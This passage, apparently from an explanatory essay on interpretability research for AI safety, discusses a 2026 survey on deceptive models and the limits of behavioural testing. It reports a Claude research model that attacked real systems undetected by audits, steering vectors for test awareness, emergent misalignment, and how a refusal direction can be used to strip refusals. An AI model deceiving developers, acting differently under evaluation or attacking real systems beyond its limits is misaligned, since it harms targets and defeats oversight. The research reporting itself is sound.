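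It therefore makes sense for most researchers to work on more immediate problems while some continue with the larger one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't ask the second group to stop, but they think researchers doing ambitious work should also show that it helps with practical tasks.

### Does understanding models make them safer?

Barez and colleagues centre their 2026 survey on this question. They argue that behavioural safety measures, such as training on human feedback and trying to provoke bad behaviour before release, are not robust to a model that deceives its developers. This is a strong reason to examine a model's internals, but they also write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

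They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and discuss how to combine it with behavioural tests. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious programmes, they compare four other research orientations: studying how models develop during training, tracing behaviour to its causes over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the research.

Barez and colleagues also discuss how interpretability research could make matters worse. A partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence, and a method that worked in the laboratory can fail in use. Attackers can use the same knowledge as defenders. For example, the finding that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request also suggests a way to remove its refusals. Money and people devoted to interpretability are also unavailable for other safety work.

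In the cases so far, internal evidence has helped people assess models more than it has helped them improve the models. Anthropic used the steering vector to test Sonnet 4.5 more realistically. The toxic persona feature helped explain emergent misalignment, but ordinary training on good examples was enough to repair it. A better assessment can still make people safer if a company acts on it, for instance by delaying a release.

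### Predicting behaviour from internals

The best predictions of a network's behaviour from its internals still come from small networks, such as the one trained on modular addition and the weight-sparse transformer that miscounts brackets in long lists. Predictions from persona vectors and probes for test awareness in ordinary chat models are much less precise.

Nobody predicted from Claude's internals that it would attack real systems. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and Anthropic applied the internal tools to the transcripts afterwards. Even then, it could not always tell what a model would have done next. The unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each further ten actions had the same independent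 chance of ending the attack, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.
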